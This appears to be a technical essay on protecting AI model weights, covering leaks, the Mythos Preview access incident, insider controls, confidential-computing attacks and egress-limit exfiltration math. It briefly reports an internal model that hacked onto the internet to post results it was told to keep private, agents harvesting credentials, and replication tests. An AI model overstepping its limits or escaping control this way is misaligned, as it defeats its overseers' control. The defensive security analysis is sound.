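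Mensch left a comment on the model's Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader might consider attribution. Mistral did not demand that Hugging Face remove the model, and the files stayed up. Users converted them back to a 16-bit format to fine-tune them and merge them with other models, although this did not restore the precision lost in rounding. Businesses had reason to avoid the model because nobody had given them a licence. Mistral did not publicly name the customer or the employee.

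Mistral had less reason to worry about its leak because it already regarded the model as old. Meta sent legal notices and Mistral responded with a joke, but the public kept the weights in both cases. Both companies lost control of their models when they handed over the files. If they had given the same people API access to models running on company servers, a careless user could have leaked a password or a set of answers, but not the model.

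### Mythos Preview: unauthorised use through a vendor

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that would use the model to secure their own software. Anthropic considered the model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) lists eight large companies as members, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, along with about 40 other organisations.

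A few members of a private online forum got in on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg, which first reported the story from documentation and a source familiar with the matter. Their route had two parts:

1. One member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models and already had permission to use some of them. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'* describes the permission as covering evaluation on the contractor's behalf.
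2. The group guessed the new model's online location from the way Anthropic had named earlier ones. It had learned about those habits from data that hackers took from Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI models.

The Mercor breach began with a compromise of LiteLLM, an open-source tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. A weakness in software used by a supplier thus helped strangers find a model belonging to the supplier's customer.

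The group reportedly used the model regularly for about two weeks but avoided cybersecurity work so that Anthropic would not notice. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no indication the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The company does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

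The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, uses "leaked", as people did for LLaMA, but the article describes only use of the model. None of the reports mentions copying of the weights. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security quoted in the article, inferred that China must already have gained access if a random forum could. He offered no evidence for this, but he also made the sound point that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access, and that each new partner made a slip more likely.

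An owner can end access of this kind, either for all customers or only for some. *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Moon, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended all access to two later models when the US government issued an order in June citing national security. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies Dragos and Cisco kept their access to the preview, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. Meta could not do this with LLaMA. But an owner can only cancel an account it knows someone is abusing, and the forum's members reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

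### The OpenAI recording case and complaints about internal access

In October 2026, American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using or trying to use a hidden device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder concealed in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company then installed a camera in the room, and the FBI says it filmed the engineer entering and checking behind the television. He had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 but had no authority to attend meetings in that room.

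Prosecutors later alleged that he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government, had uploaded some recordings to Dropbox and had kept photographs of a document marked "confidential", according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. He denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that a prosecutor told the court that one of the engineer's devices held 540 recordings, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and that his computer contained trade-secret material. A week earlier, prosecutors had said they were not aware of any evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, and the trial is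 due to begin on 20 January.

Mint's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that OpenAI said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, he was trying to listen to conversations between executives.

Some former employees told Reuters that the discovery had not surprised them. In the report, carried by The Indian Express, five people familiar with the company said that staff had complained about lax controls since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and disorder may once have protected it, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed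 the security of its internal tools, which staff often modified.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one contains neither all of its code nor the weights. It also said that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Outsiders cannot check either account. Reuters did not name the people who complained, and OpenAI has a strong interest in appearing secure. The complaints have some outside support from the security firm Hacktron AI, which said that three of its researchers broke into employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and reached the shared repository from there.

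Neither the criminal case nor the complaints establish that anyone stole weights. But the complaints suggest that for years OpenAI let staff see far more than their jobs required, and a company used to such broad access may find it hard to restrict access to model weights.

### What each control prevents

The most direct control is to give fewer people permission to read the weights. The company lists everyone who has permission, removes those who don't need it and makes each remaining permission expire unless someone renews it. The list has to include administrators who could grant themselves access, and anyone who can read backups or research copies. Removing people reduces *n* in the calculation above, but those who remain can still copy the weights, and outsiders have more reason to steal their passwords.

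Two-person approval guards against an insider with read access who acts alone. The insider requests a particular checkpoint and gives a reason, and the storage system releases it only after a second person agrees. This also stops an outsider who has stolen only one account. The rule is weak if the second person approves everything within seconds, which is likely when requests come in all day. It is also weak if one administrator can switch it off, so changes to the approval system must require two people as well. Two people who conspire can still copy a model, but recruiting an accomplice is risky because the person approached may report it.

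At SL3, RAND adds narrow software interfaces that make the weights harder to copy. The weights stay on a server. A researcher sends it a job, such as "run these 500 test questions" or "fine-tune on this dataset", and gets back only the results.

However, the interface has to limit what it returns. Researchers who study a model's inner workings often want the numbers that go into and come out of a layer. If the layer multiplies each input *x* by a table of weights *W* with 8,192 columns to give an output *y* = *Wx*, then 8,192 suitably varied pairs of *x* and *y* are enough to calculate every number in the table. An interface that returned unlimited exact values would therefore let users reconstruct the weights. Designers can prevent this by returning summaries, rounding the numbers, or capping and recording how many each user receives.

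Device-bound credentials tie an account to a particular machine. A chip in the employee's laptop creates a secret key and never releases it. At each login the server sends a random number, the chip signs it, and the server checks the signature, so a stolen password is useless on another computer. In the Mythos case, such a check might have kept the contractor's acquaintances from logging in on their own machines, although he could still have let them work through his. Device-bound credentials guard against borrowed and stolen accounts, but they don't stop an employee from copying weights on a company laptop, because that laptop passes every check.

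Security staff can monitor for people who use valid access in unusual ways, such as reading a model outside their project for the first time, copying one to an unfamiliar server, or making a large transfer the week before they resign. But monitoring also flags many innocent events. Suppose 500 people each read weights 40 times a month, and the system wrongly flags one read in 200. Staff would get 100 false alarms a month and might miss a real theft among them. With 25 readers there would be five false alarms, and someone could phone each person to ask about the read. Monitoring therefore works much better after the company has cut the number of people who can read the weights. It works less well against people who know what staff are looking for, as the forum's avoidance of cybersecurity prompts suggests.

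Vendor segregation limits what a contractor's account can reach. The owner gives each outside firm its own environment, containing only the models it is testing. The server also checks permission for each model at every request, so it refuses an unauthorised user who guesses a model's address. Such a guess should never have been enough to reach Mythos Preview, but it is unclear from the published accounts exactly which check failed. If Anthropic's statement is right, the separation between the vendor and Anthropic's own systems seems to have held. Segregation cannot protect weights once the owner has sent them to the vendor, and Mistral lost its model that way.

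### What the controls cost in research speed

A narrow interface mainly burdens the people who work closest to the model. Someone who only compares answers to test questions will hardly notice it, but someone looking for an arithmetic error in a new way of storing the weights may need something the interface does not offer and have to wait until another team builds it.

Requiring a second person to approve each use of a protected model delays research. If 40 researchers each load a model three times a day and wait 15 minutes for approval each time, they wait a total of 30 hours a day, or 150 in a five-day week. If one approval lasts a week, the total falls to 10 hours a week, but a dishonest researcher then has a week in which to make copies. A company can ease this trade-off by letting approved jobs run without further checks on servers that cannot send the weights elsewhere, and requiring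 a second person's approval only to move a copy off those servers.

The published evidence on what AI companies give up for security is mostly testimony. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition was so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, says two employees warned top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped from testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to meet release dates. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report. It gave up more for security after the escape. One person told Reuters that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure.

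Restrictions can also harm the exchange of ideas. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because useful ideas often come from people on other projects. But a researcher can learn from a colleague's result without being able to download the model that produced it, so restricting access to weights probably hinders this exchange less than restricting access to any of a lab's other secrets.

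### AI agents that hold credentials

A coding agent that works under an engineer's account can read whatever the engineer can, so a company should treat it as a possible insider. It might copy weights because an attacker has planted instructions in a file it reads, because a dishonest employee tells it to, or because it pursues its task in a way nobody intended. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes an internal OpenAI model that was told to keep its benchmark results private but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the skills an agent would need to copy itself, such as obtaining computing power and moving weights to a new machine. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, two models succeeded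 in more than 60% of these tests. AISI ran them in simplified, controlled settings, saw no model try to replicate spontaneously, and judged that an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. Those models are now old. The agents that entered Hugging Face in July 2026 gathered credentials on a real company's network, though nobody has reported that they copied weights. The controls for human insiders also work for agents if the company gives each agent its own identity, with credentials that expire when the task ends and no permission to read weights. An agent also shouldn't count as the second person in a two-person approval, since text planted in a request could cause it to approve.

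## How weights are read from a running server and how hardware protects them

Permissions and approvals control who may open a file of weights, but an inference server that is answering users has already loaded those weights into memory. Anyone who controls the host machine can try to read them there, even without permission to open the file. This includes cloud administrators, technicians who service the racks, and intruders who have taken over the host.

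### Why encryption on disk and in transit stops too early

Weights that are encrypted on disk and on the network are normally decrypted by the time the accelerator computes with them. They could in principle stay encrypted in the accelerator's memory until they are used, but decrypting them fast enough is hard. Many models use every weight for every token. A model of this kind with 70 billion one-byte weights, making 50 passes a second, reads 3.5 terabytes a second. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that one processor core encrypts at most about 13.9 gigabytes a second with a standard cipher, so keeping up would take about 250 cores doing nothing else. A dedicated circuit would be much faster, and server processors have one for their main memory. But Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, say that NVIDIA's accelerators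 do not encrypt their own memory even in confidential mode, because the delay on every read would be prohibitive.

On a rented server, a program called the hypervisor runs the customers' virtual machines. Whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read the memory of all of them without exploiting a security flaw.

Someone with limited rights on a server may gain full control of it through a flawed driver, the software that controls its accelerator. Infosecurity Magazine's *GPU Rowhammer Attack Enables Privilege Escalation and Full System Compromise* describes GPUBreach, an attack that researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated in 2026. It builds on Rowhammer, a weakness of dense memory chips in which heavy use of one row of cells can flip bits in the next row. An ordinary program on a graphics card used these flips to gain access to all of the card's memory, then exploited flaws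 in NVIDIA's driver to take over the computer. The researchers showed that an attacker could, under certain conditions, extract language-model weights.

NVIDIA had recommended error correction, which repairs flipped bits, as the defence against Rowhammer. *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) reports that a later attack, GPUThor, defeats error correction on workstation cards. The largest models run on datacentre accelerators with a different kind of memory, so neither GPUThor nor the earlier attack shows that anyone could copy a frontier model this way. Both still give operators a good reason to keep strangers' programs off any accelerator that holds valuable weights.

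### Three classes of exposure, and weights scattered in memory

Jain and colleagues consider a developer that rents its servers. It trusts its own virtual machine and drivers but not the hardware around them. They name three classes of attacker:

- another tenant's virtual machine, or a server that plays no part in running the model, which reaches the accelerator's memory over the management network or the bus (the data path between processor and accelerator);
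- an accelerator belonging to somebody else on the same high-speed links, which may be able to see its neighbour's memory;
- a person with physical access, who attaches equipment to the server and records the data passing through it.

Earlier researchers had demonstrated two of these routes. TunnelS used a server outside the deployment to copy accelerator memory without interrupting the service, and Hermes rebuilt a model exactly from recorded bus traffic. There is less evidence that weights can be stolen through a neighbouring accelerator. Jain and colleagues cite work on a related network technology, but they cite no theft of weights by this route and do not test one.

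All of these attackers get raw bytes without labels. That is normally enough, because serving software stores the weights in long unbroken stretches, in the order of the model's layers. CloakLM, a change to the serving software, disturbs this order in three ways:

1. It fills the bus with harmless traffic, which slows down a thief's copying and adds noise to any recording.
2. It loads the layers in a random order.
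3. It scatters the weights over the accelerator's memory in pages of 2 megabytes and can reshuffle them while the service runs. The accelerator's page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical locations, keep track of every piece, so the model computes as before.

In two models tested, more than 90% of the address ranges lay in unbroken stretches with the usual layout, compared with less than 3% with CloakLM. The researchers then tried to rebuild models from copies of accelerator memory. In about eight hours, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes with the usual layout but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes with CloakLM.

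This second result depends on the attacker's method, which in the test was to try different orders of the pieces until one gave the right output. With 32 pages of 2 megabytes each, there are 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, possible orders. But an attacker might not need to try them all, because pieces from the same table of weights probably have statistical traits in common that could help in reassembling them. Jain and colleagues did not test an attacker who uses such traits, and they concede that determined attackers may get past the protection.

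The evidence on bus recording is weaker still. The CloakLM test emulated the recording in software and used a small model that sorts inputs into two classes. CloakLM cut the stolen copy's accuracy from about 0.9 to about 0.5, no better than chance. The extra traffic also raised the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to over eight minutes, which helps only if someone notices the copying before it finishes.

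Answers did not take measurably longer, even with a reshuffle every thousand or so steps. Loading took about 9 seconds longer for an 8-billion-parameter model and about 35 seconds longer for a 30-billion-parameter model, the largest tested.

CloakLM's threat model excludes attackers who control the operating system, hypervisor or firmware of the serving machine, and those who can read the page tables or alter the programs on the accelerator. Access to the page tables matters most because they record how to put the pieces back in order, and GPUBreach worked by tampering with such tables. Jain and colleagues claim only to make reconstruction more expensive, ideally more expensive than training a similar model. Their defence is useful against an outsider on the same hardware, but not against a dishonest cloud administrator.

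### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing uses hardware to shut the administrator out. Intel's technology for whole virtual machines is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. An older Intel technology, SGX, protects selected parts of a program, and Intel now plans to end it in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. NVIDIA has a matching mode for its accelerators. Engineers call the protected area an enclave, or a trusted execution environment. For a model owner, the process runs like this:

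1. **Measured start-up.** As the virtual machine loads, the processor computes a hash of its software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software. It stores the result, the launch measurement, where the hypervisor should be unable to change it.
2. **Attestation.** The processor signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, and the accelerator supplies a signed report on itself. The owner's key server checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the approved value. It also sends a fresh random number for the report to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
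3. **Release of the decryption key.** If everything matches, the key server sends the key for the weights, encrypted so that only the attested virtual machine can open it. Until then, the host has only an encrypted file.
4. **Encrypted links.** The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and sends them to the accelerators over an encrypted connection. NVIDIA's mode also encrypts the links between accelerators. The accelerator releases the keys for these connections only after attestation succeeds.
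5. **Isolated execution.** The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and blocks the hypervisor from reading or changing it. The accelerator blocks outside access to its own memory.

Published accounts disagree about that last step. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights remain encrypted in accelerator memory, while Jain and colleagues say the accelerator only controls who may read them. Jain and colleagues are more convincing because they give a technical reason and cite a dedicated study of NVIDIA's design, whereas Asad and Grunseid say they audited no security property. Someone who could probe the accelerator's memory directly might therefore still read the weights. Doing so would be harder than tapping main memory, which comes in removable modules, because the accelerator's memory is sealed in the same package as the chip.

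The protection also covers only the machines that support it. Jain and colleagues point out that it does not cover the ordinary network between racks, and that if a model is spread over several machines, a single unprotected one is enough to break the protection.

Attestation proves which software started, but not that the software is sound. If the serving program has a flaw that lets outsiders run code, the measurement will still be correct, and an intruder who exploits the flaw will be working inside the protected area.

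Attestation also does not prove where the software runs. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a connection to a compromised machine after the client has checked a genuine one. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's private processing system for WhatsApp, among others. For a model owner, the danger is that a key server will check a genuine machine and then encrypt the key to a compromised one.

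### What the protection costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models with confidential mode on and off, using one Intel server with eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators. Chrapek and Copik (2025) had measured the older H100 in *Confidential LLM Inference*.

| Hardware | Workload | Loss of speed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One B200 | Answering users, tuned software | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
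| Four B200s | Answering users, tuned software | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Answering users, tuned software | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Answering users, software as shipped | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| H100 | Answering users | 4–8% | Chrapek and Copik |

The gap between 1% and 40% comes mostly from how the software sends commands to the accelerator. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one command took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. Their test program sent about 181 commands for each step of text generation, so confidential mode added 2.2 milliseconds per step. The whole step went from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds, so sending commands accounted for more than half of the delay. When the program recorded the full sequence of commands once and replayed it as a single unit, the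 step took 2.50 milliseconds normally and 2.59 in confidential mode, which shows that the arithmetic inside the accelerator was hardly slower.

These fixed overheads take up a smaller share of larger jobs. Chrapek and Copik found that the loss shrank as inputs and batches grew, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), the larger of the two models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode than without it, which matters for capacity planning.

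Loading isn't much of an obstacle. Each accelerator received encrypted data at about 10 gigabytes a second, so eight in parallel could load a terabyte in roughly 13 seconds.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor that benefits from low figures, although they describe their method in detail and say that NVIDIA has reported similar results. They did not measure start-up, attestation or models spread over several machines. Jain and colleagues cite older measurements of 10–20% extra delay to explain why most inference still runs without this protection. By the newer figures, an operator willing to tune its software has little reason to go without the protection because of speed.

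### Physical attacks on enclaves and attestation

In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke the processor side of this protection with interposers, small circuit boards that sit between a server's memory and its motherboard. The boards used in the two earliest attacks described below cost $50 to $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025).

| Attack | What it required | What it broke | Vendors' reply |
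|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | An interposer on a server with the older DDR4 memory | Secrecy of SGX memory | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | An interposer on a DDR4 server | Protection of memory in SGX and SEV-SNP | Intel: out of scope; AMD: no fix planned |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Brief physical access and control of the operating system's core, on current DDR5 memory | Secrecy of memory, including the keys that sign Intel's attestation reports | Intel: out of scope; AMD: no fix planned |
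| DDRop (2026) | Brief physical access and control of the server's software, on DDR5 memory | The assumption that memory holds the latest data; on TDX, also secrecy and attestation | Both: outside their threat models |

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models, the lists of attacks their products are supposed to withstand. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the new research did not change the company's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations for the same reason, as does AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, apparently the company's response to Battering RAM. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies responded to DDRop in the same way.

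Two design decisions made these attacks possible. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled result, so an observer can recognise values without decrypting them. DDRop exploits the lack of a freshness guarantee, meaning that the processor can tell that memory is properly encrypted but not that it is current. If an attacker suppresses an update, the processor keeps using the old data. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), designers left freshness out so that memory protection could cover the large memories of cloud servers. A consumer version of SGX varied its encryption with every write and resisted the attacks that rely on repetition. Fixing either weakness in server processors requires hardware changes, so owners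 of existing machines can't expect an update to fix it completely.

A forged attestation report is more useful to a weight thief than a brief look at memory, because the owner's key server will then send the key to a machine the thief controls. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used their DDRop attack to make their own virtual machine pass attestation on TDX as if it were trusted. Under TDX's default setting, they could also switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and copy its memory. A stricter optional setting is meant to protect other customers' machines from such tampering, but it does not stop the forgery.

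If the key server accepts a report from any genuine chip, a thief can extract a signing key from a server bought for the purpose, without going near the owner's datacentre. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers behind TEE.fail as saying that attestation on NVIDIA's accelerators relies on the processor's protected virtual machine, so their attack breaks attestation for both the processor and the accelerator. The owner can limit the damage by having the key server accept only chips known to be in the owner's racks. *TEE Anchor* proposes something similar, in which an organisation endorses its own machines.

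Vendors treat attacks that need no physical access differently. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how a team at ETH Zurich used malicious start-up firmware to leave SEV-SNP's table of memory permissions unset, while the machine reported no problem. The team could then read protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD tells customers not to trust a host's firmware, so the attack fell within its threat model. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes dated from November 2025, months before the public disclosure.

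In September 2026, *Mior* (2026) presented another software-only attack on the same internal wiring, with similar results. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a worse attack, in which researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind attestation from AMD's older Milan-generation processors. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* reports a fix for a physical attack that AMD considered out of scope, so that label does not always rule out a fix.

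### Who controls the hardware

In its own datacentre, a developer owns the host, the hypervisor and the building, so the main threats are its own administrators and technicians, and intruders. Confidential computing blocks the ordinary ways administrators could read weights, and locked cages and cameras make it hard to fit an interposer unseen. The developer also knows which chips it bought, so it can easily run a key server that refuses all others.

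In a third-party cloud, the provider controls the racks, the firmware and the hypervisor, so its administrators could read the weights at will unless confidential computing is in use. Confidential computing has the most to offer in this setting because it is supposed to protect the weights even from the provider. To read them, an administrator would then need an unpatched flaw like Fabricked or physical access to the rack.

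*TEE Anchor* argues that guarded datacentres resist physical attacks better, which is true of attacks by outsiders. But De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways to get the brief physical access their attack needed: an insider who can reach the racks, tampering during delivery, and an order from police or a government. The provider's guards would stop none of these if the provider were cooperating. A customer who rents a server cannot inspect it in person, so the model owner still has to trust the provider, though for fewer things than before.

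When the model runs on a customer's own server, the possible thief owns the machine and can keep it for years and attach equipment in private. The developer can still demand attestation before it releases a key, which will stop a curious employee with an administrator's password. Attestation is weak against the customer as an organisation, because the customer normally has physical access and Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their processors' security guarantees. If the customer has enough assets to be worth suing, a contract probably protects the model better than the processor does.

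Consumer machines offer less hardware protection. The Next Web's *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM* reports that AMD disabled memory encryption on its consumer processors through a firmware update and now offers it only on the professional line. Phones have secure chips for small secrets such as payment keys, but a language model is far too large to fit in one, so it runs in main memory. A model of 3 billion parameters at 4 bits takes up 1.5 gigabytes, which the phone's owner can copy in minutes after getting past the software protections. Developers should therefore put a model on phones only if they can accept it being copied.

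Tamper-detecting hardware may eventually protect weights better. AMD has announced chips that detect physical attacks and will not start after tampering, with samples due in the second half of 2027, according to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*. These are specialised chips for uses such as defence systems and network equipment, not the server processors that host large models, and AMD says they are not tamper-proof.

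### What the running state leaks

A server can keep its weights safe and still expose the data it is processing. Asad and Grunseid list users' prompts, generated text and cached computations as data left unprotected in memory or on internal links when confidential mode is off. If the server is running an agent, the exposed data also includes the agent's notes, its files and often its passwords for other systems.

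Scattering the weights does not protect users' prompts. CloakLM relies on fragments of the weights being useless on their own, but fragments of text are still readable. A 2-megabyte fragment is longer than most novels, and a password fits in a few bytes. The owner can also protect the weights before the service starts, whereas prompts keep arriving while it runs and pass through the processor's memory on their way to the accelerator. An attacker who breaks only the processor's enclave after the weights have loaded may therefore find little of the model there, but can read new conversations as they come in.

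Attackers can also read data left in memory after a program has finished with it. Jain and colleagues leave these attacks outside CloakLM's scope but cite LeftoverLocals, 2024 research in which one program recovered another's language-model answers from uncleared accelerator memory. Operators can prevent this by wiping memory between users or by not sharing accelerators between tenants.

Encryption also leaves the size and timing of data transfers visible. By measuring delays on shared connections, an observer can roughly infer a model's size or architecture, though not its weights. NVIDIA restricts precise timers and performance-measuring tools in confidential mode for this reason. The host can still see when encrypted data moves and how much, which probably reveals how busy the service is and how long its answers are. A conversation takes up only kilobytes, so an egress limit that would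 hold back a terabyte of weights would not stop a conversation from being sent out.

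## How much can leave through a platform's outgoing traffic

A thief who can read a model's weights in a server's memory still has to get them out of the datacentre. Someone inside the building might carry them out on a disk, but a remote intruder has only the network, and the weights are far larger than anything the server normally sends. A trillion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up 2 terabytes, as much as about 670 million pages of text at about 3 kilobytes each.

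### How egress limits turn size into time

An AI system's size alone does little to protect it from being copied. An ordinary server connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry 2 terabytes in 27 minutes. An egress limit caps how much data may leave a server or datacentre in a given time. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, the same transfer takes 200 days, and someone may notice it during that time.

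A service that sends text can work under a tight cap on outgoing traffic because its answers are small. The operator measures what its customers need and allows little more. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, count this among the simplest and most effective defences. They cite a 2024 proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, who also suggested compressing the answers before they leave so that the operator can set the cap even lower. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), one of whom works at Anthropic, report in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that the company uses egress limits, citing its May 2025 announcement.

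An operator needs to cap the datacentre's total outgoing traffic as well as each server's, because an intruder may control many servers. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. For a 2-terabyte model, each server would send only 200 megabytes, which takes under half an hour at a steady 10 gigabytes a day.

A cap on outgoing traffic doesn't help if the thief can get most of the data elsewhere. If the thief has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights from a poorly guarded storage system, only the decryption key, typically 32 bytes, has to leave the protected server. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that a developer has to protect its backups and key servers as well as the machines that serve customers.

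The benefit of slowing a transfer depends on how long the delay is. A transfer that takes days or weeks gives the security team time to find the intruder and cut the connection. If it takes years, the model may be obsolete by the time the thief has all of it.

### A formula for the time to copy a model

Brown and colleagues estimated how long a theft would take from a well-controlled server. In their scenario, the intruder has taken over an inference server from a distance and can read the unencrypted weights. The operator allows only as much outgoing traffic as customers need, and inspects it to make sure that it consists of properly formed answers. The intruder therefore has to hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers, a practice known as steganography, and send them to customer accounts under the intruder's control. The time this takes, in days, is

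*T* = *M* × *c* / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

where

- *M* is the size of the model in bits before compression;
- *c* is the fraction of that size left after compression, so 1/32 means that the thief has made the file 32 times smaller;
- *E* is the number of bits the service sends to an average user each day;
- *N* is the number of accounts the intruder uses each day;
- *s* is the fraction of each answer that can carry hidden data.

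If the operator has the same chance *p* of detecting the theft on each day, the intruder finishes undetected with probability

(1 − *p*)ᵀ

The researchers chose values that roughly fit a theft of GPT-4. They assumed 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, so *M* is 2.88 × 10¹³ bits, or 3.6 terabytes. An average user of a text-only service receives ten pages of 500 words a day, which makes *E* 240,000 bits. The service has about 100 million daily users, and they assumed that an intruder could run up to 0.2% of these accounts, or 200,000, before the activity became easy to detect. A tenth of each answer carries hidden data. The intruder then receives

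240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 × 10⁹ bits a day

which is 600 megabytes. Dividing *M* by this figure gives 6,000 days, more than 16 years. If the thief first compresses the weights to 1/32 of their size, the time falls to 187.5 days. With a daily detection chance of 0.1%, the intruder has about a 0.2% chance of getting away with the full-size model and an 83% chance with the compressed one.

The cap on total traffic accounts for little of the 6,000 days. All 100 million users together receive 2.4 × 10¹³ bits a day, so a thief who could use the service's whole output would have the model in 1.2 days. The remaining factor of 5,000 comes from assuming that the thief controls only one account in 500 and can use only a tenth of each answer. Both assumptions depend on the operator catching fraudulent accounts and inspecting outgoing messages, without which the cap would delay the theft by only about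 a day.

The assumed 200,000 accounts may be too many. Anthropic counted only about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all the imitation campaigns it reported in February. With 24,000 accounts in use every day, the compressed theft would take about 1,560 days and succeed 21% of the time. The formula also assumes that requests from all these accounts reach servers the intruder controls, which is far from certain when a service spreads its traffic over many machines.

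The detection chance is also a guess, and Brown and colleagues say it depends heavily on the situation. At 0.1% a day, the operator needs 693 days to have a 50% chance of catching an intruder, which fits RAND's observation that advanced intruders often go unnoticed for years. If better monitoring raised the figure to 1% a day, the chance of stealing the compressed model would fall from 83% to 15%. The researchers acknowledge that their model leaves out two things that would help the defender: an intruder who sends more data is probably easier to notice, and compressing the weights takes computing work on the hijacked server, which could also reveal the intruder.

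### What images, voice and video change

The hidden data has to fit inside what the service normally sends, so a service that sends more gives the thief more room. A single image of 1.5 megabytes contains as much data as 500 pages of text. Brown and colleagues estimated the traffic for four kinds of service, and the formula gives these times for the same model and the same 200,000 accounts:

| What an average user receives each day | Bits per user | Time for the full-size model | Time at 1/32 of the size |
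|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 240,000 | 6,000 days | 187.5 days |
| The text and one image | 12.2 million | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The text, the image and 30 minutes of voice | 243 million | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 9.2 billion | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Adding one image a day cuts the time the theft takes from half a year to less than four days, and raises the thief's chance of escaping detection from 83% to more than 99%. The researchers were guessing that video might be used on this scale in the future, perhaps for chatbots with moving faces. In all four cases they kept the share of hidden data at a tenth, although they thought images and sound might be able to hide more.

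The operator can recover much of the lost time by changing how its datacentre is laid out. In many services, a separate program generates the images or speech, and the language model sends it only a short text. Brown and colleagues suggest putting the language model on its own servers and capping the bandwidth between them and the machines that produce the media. An intruder on the language model's servers then faces the same limit as in a text-only service. This does not work for a model that generates images or sound itself, because its own servers need the higher bandwidth.

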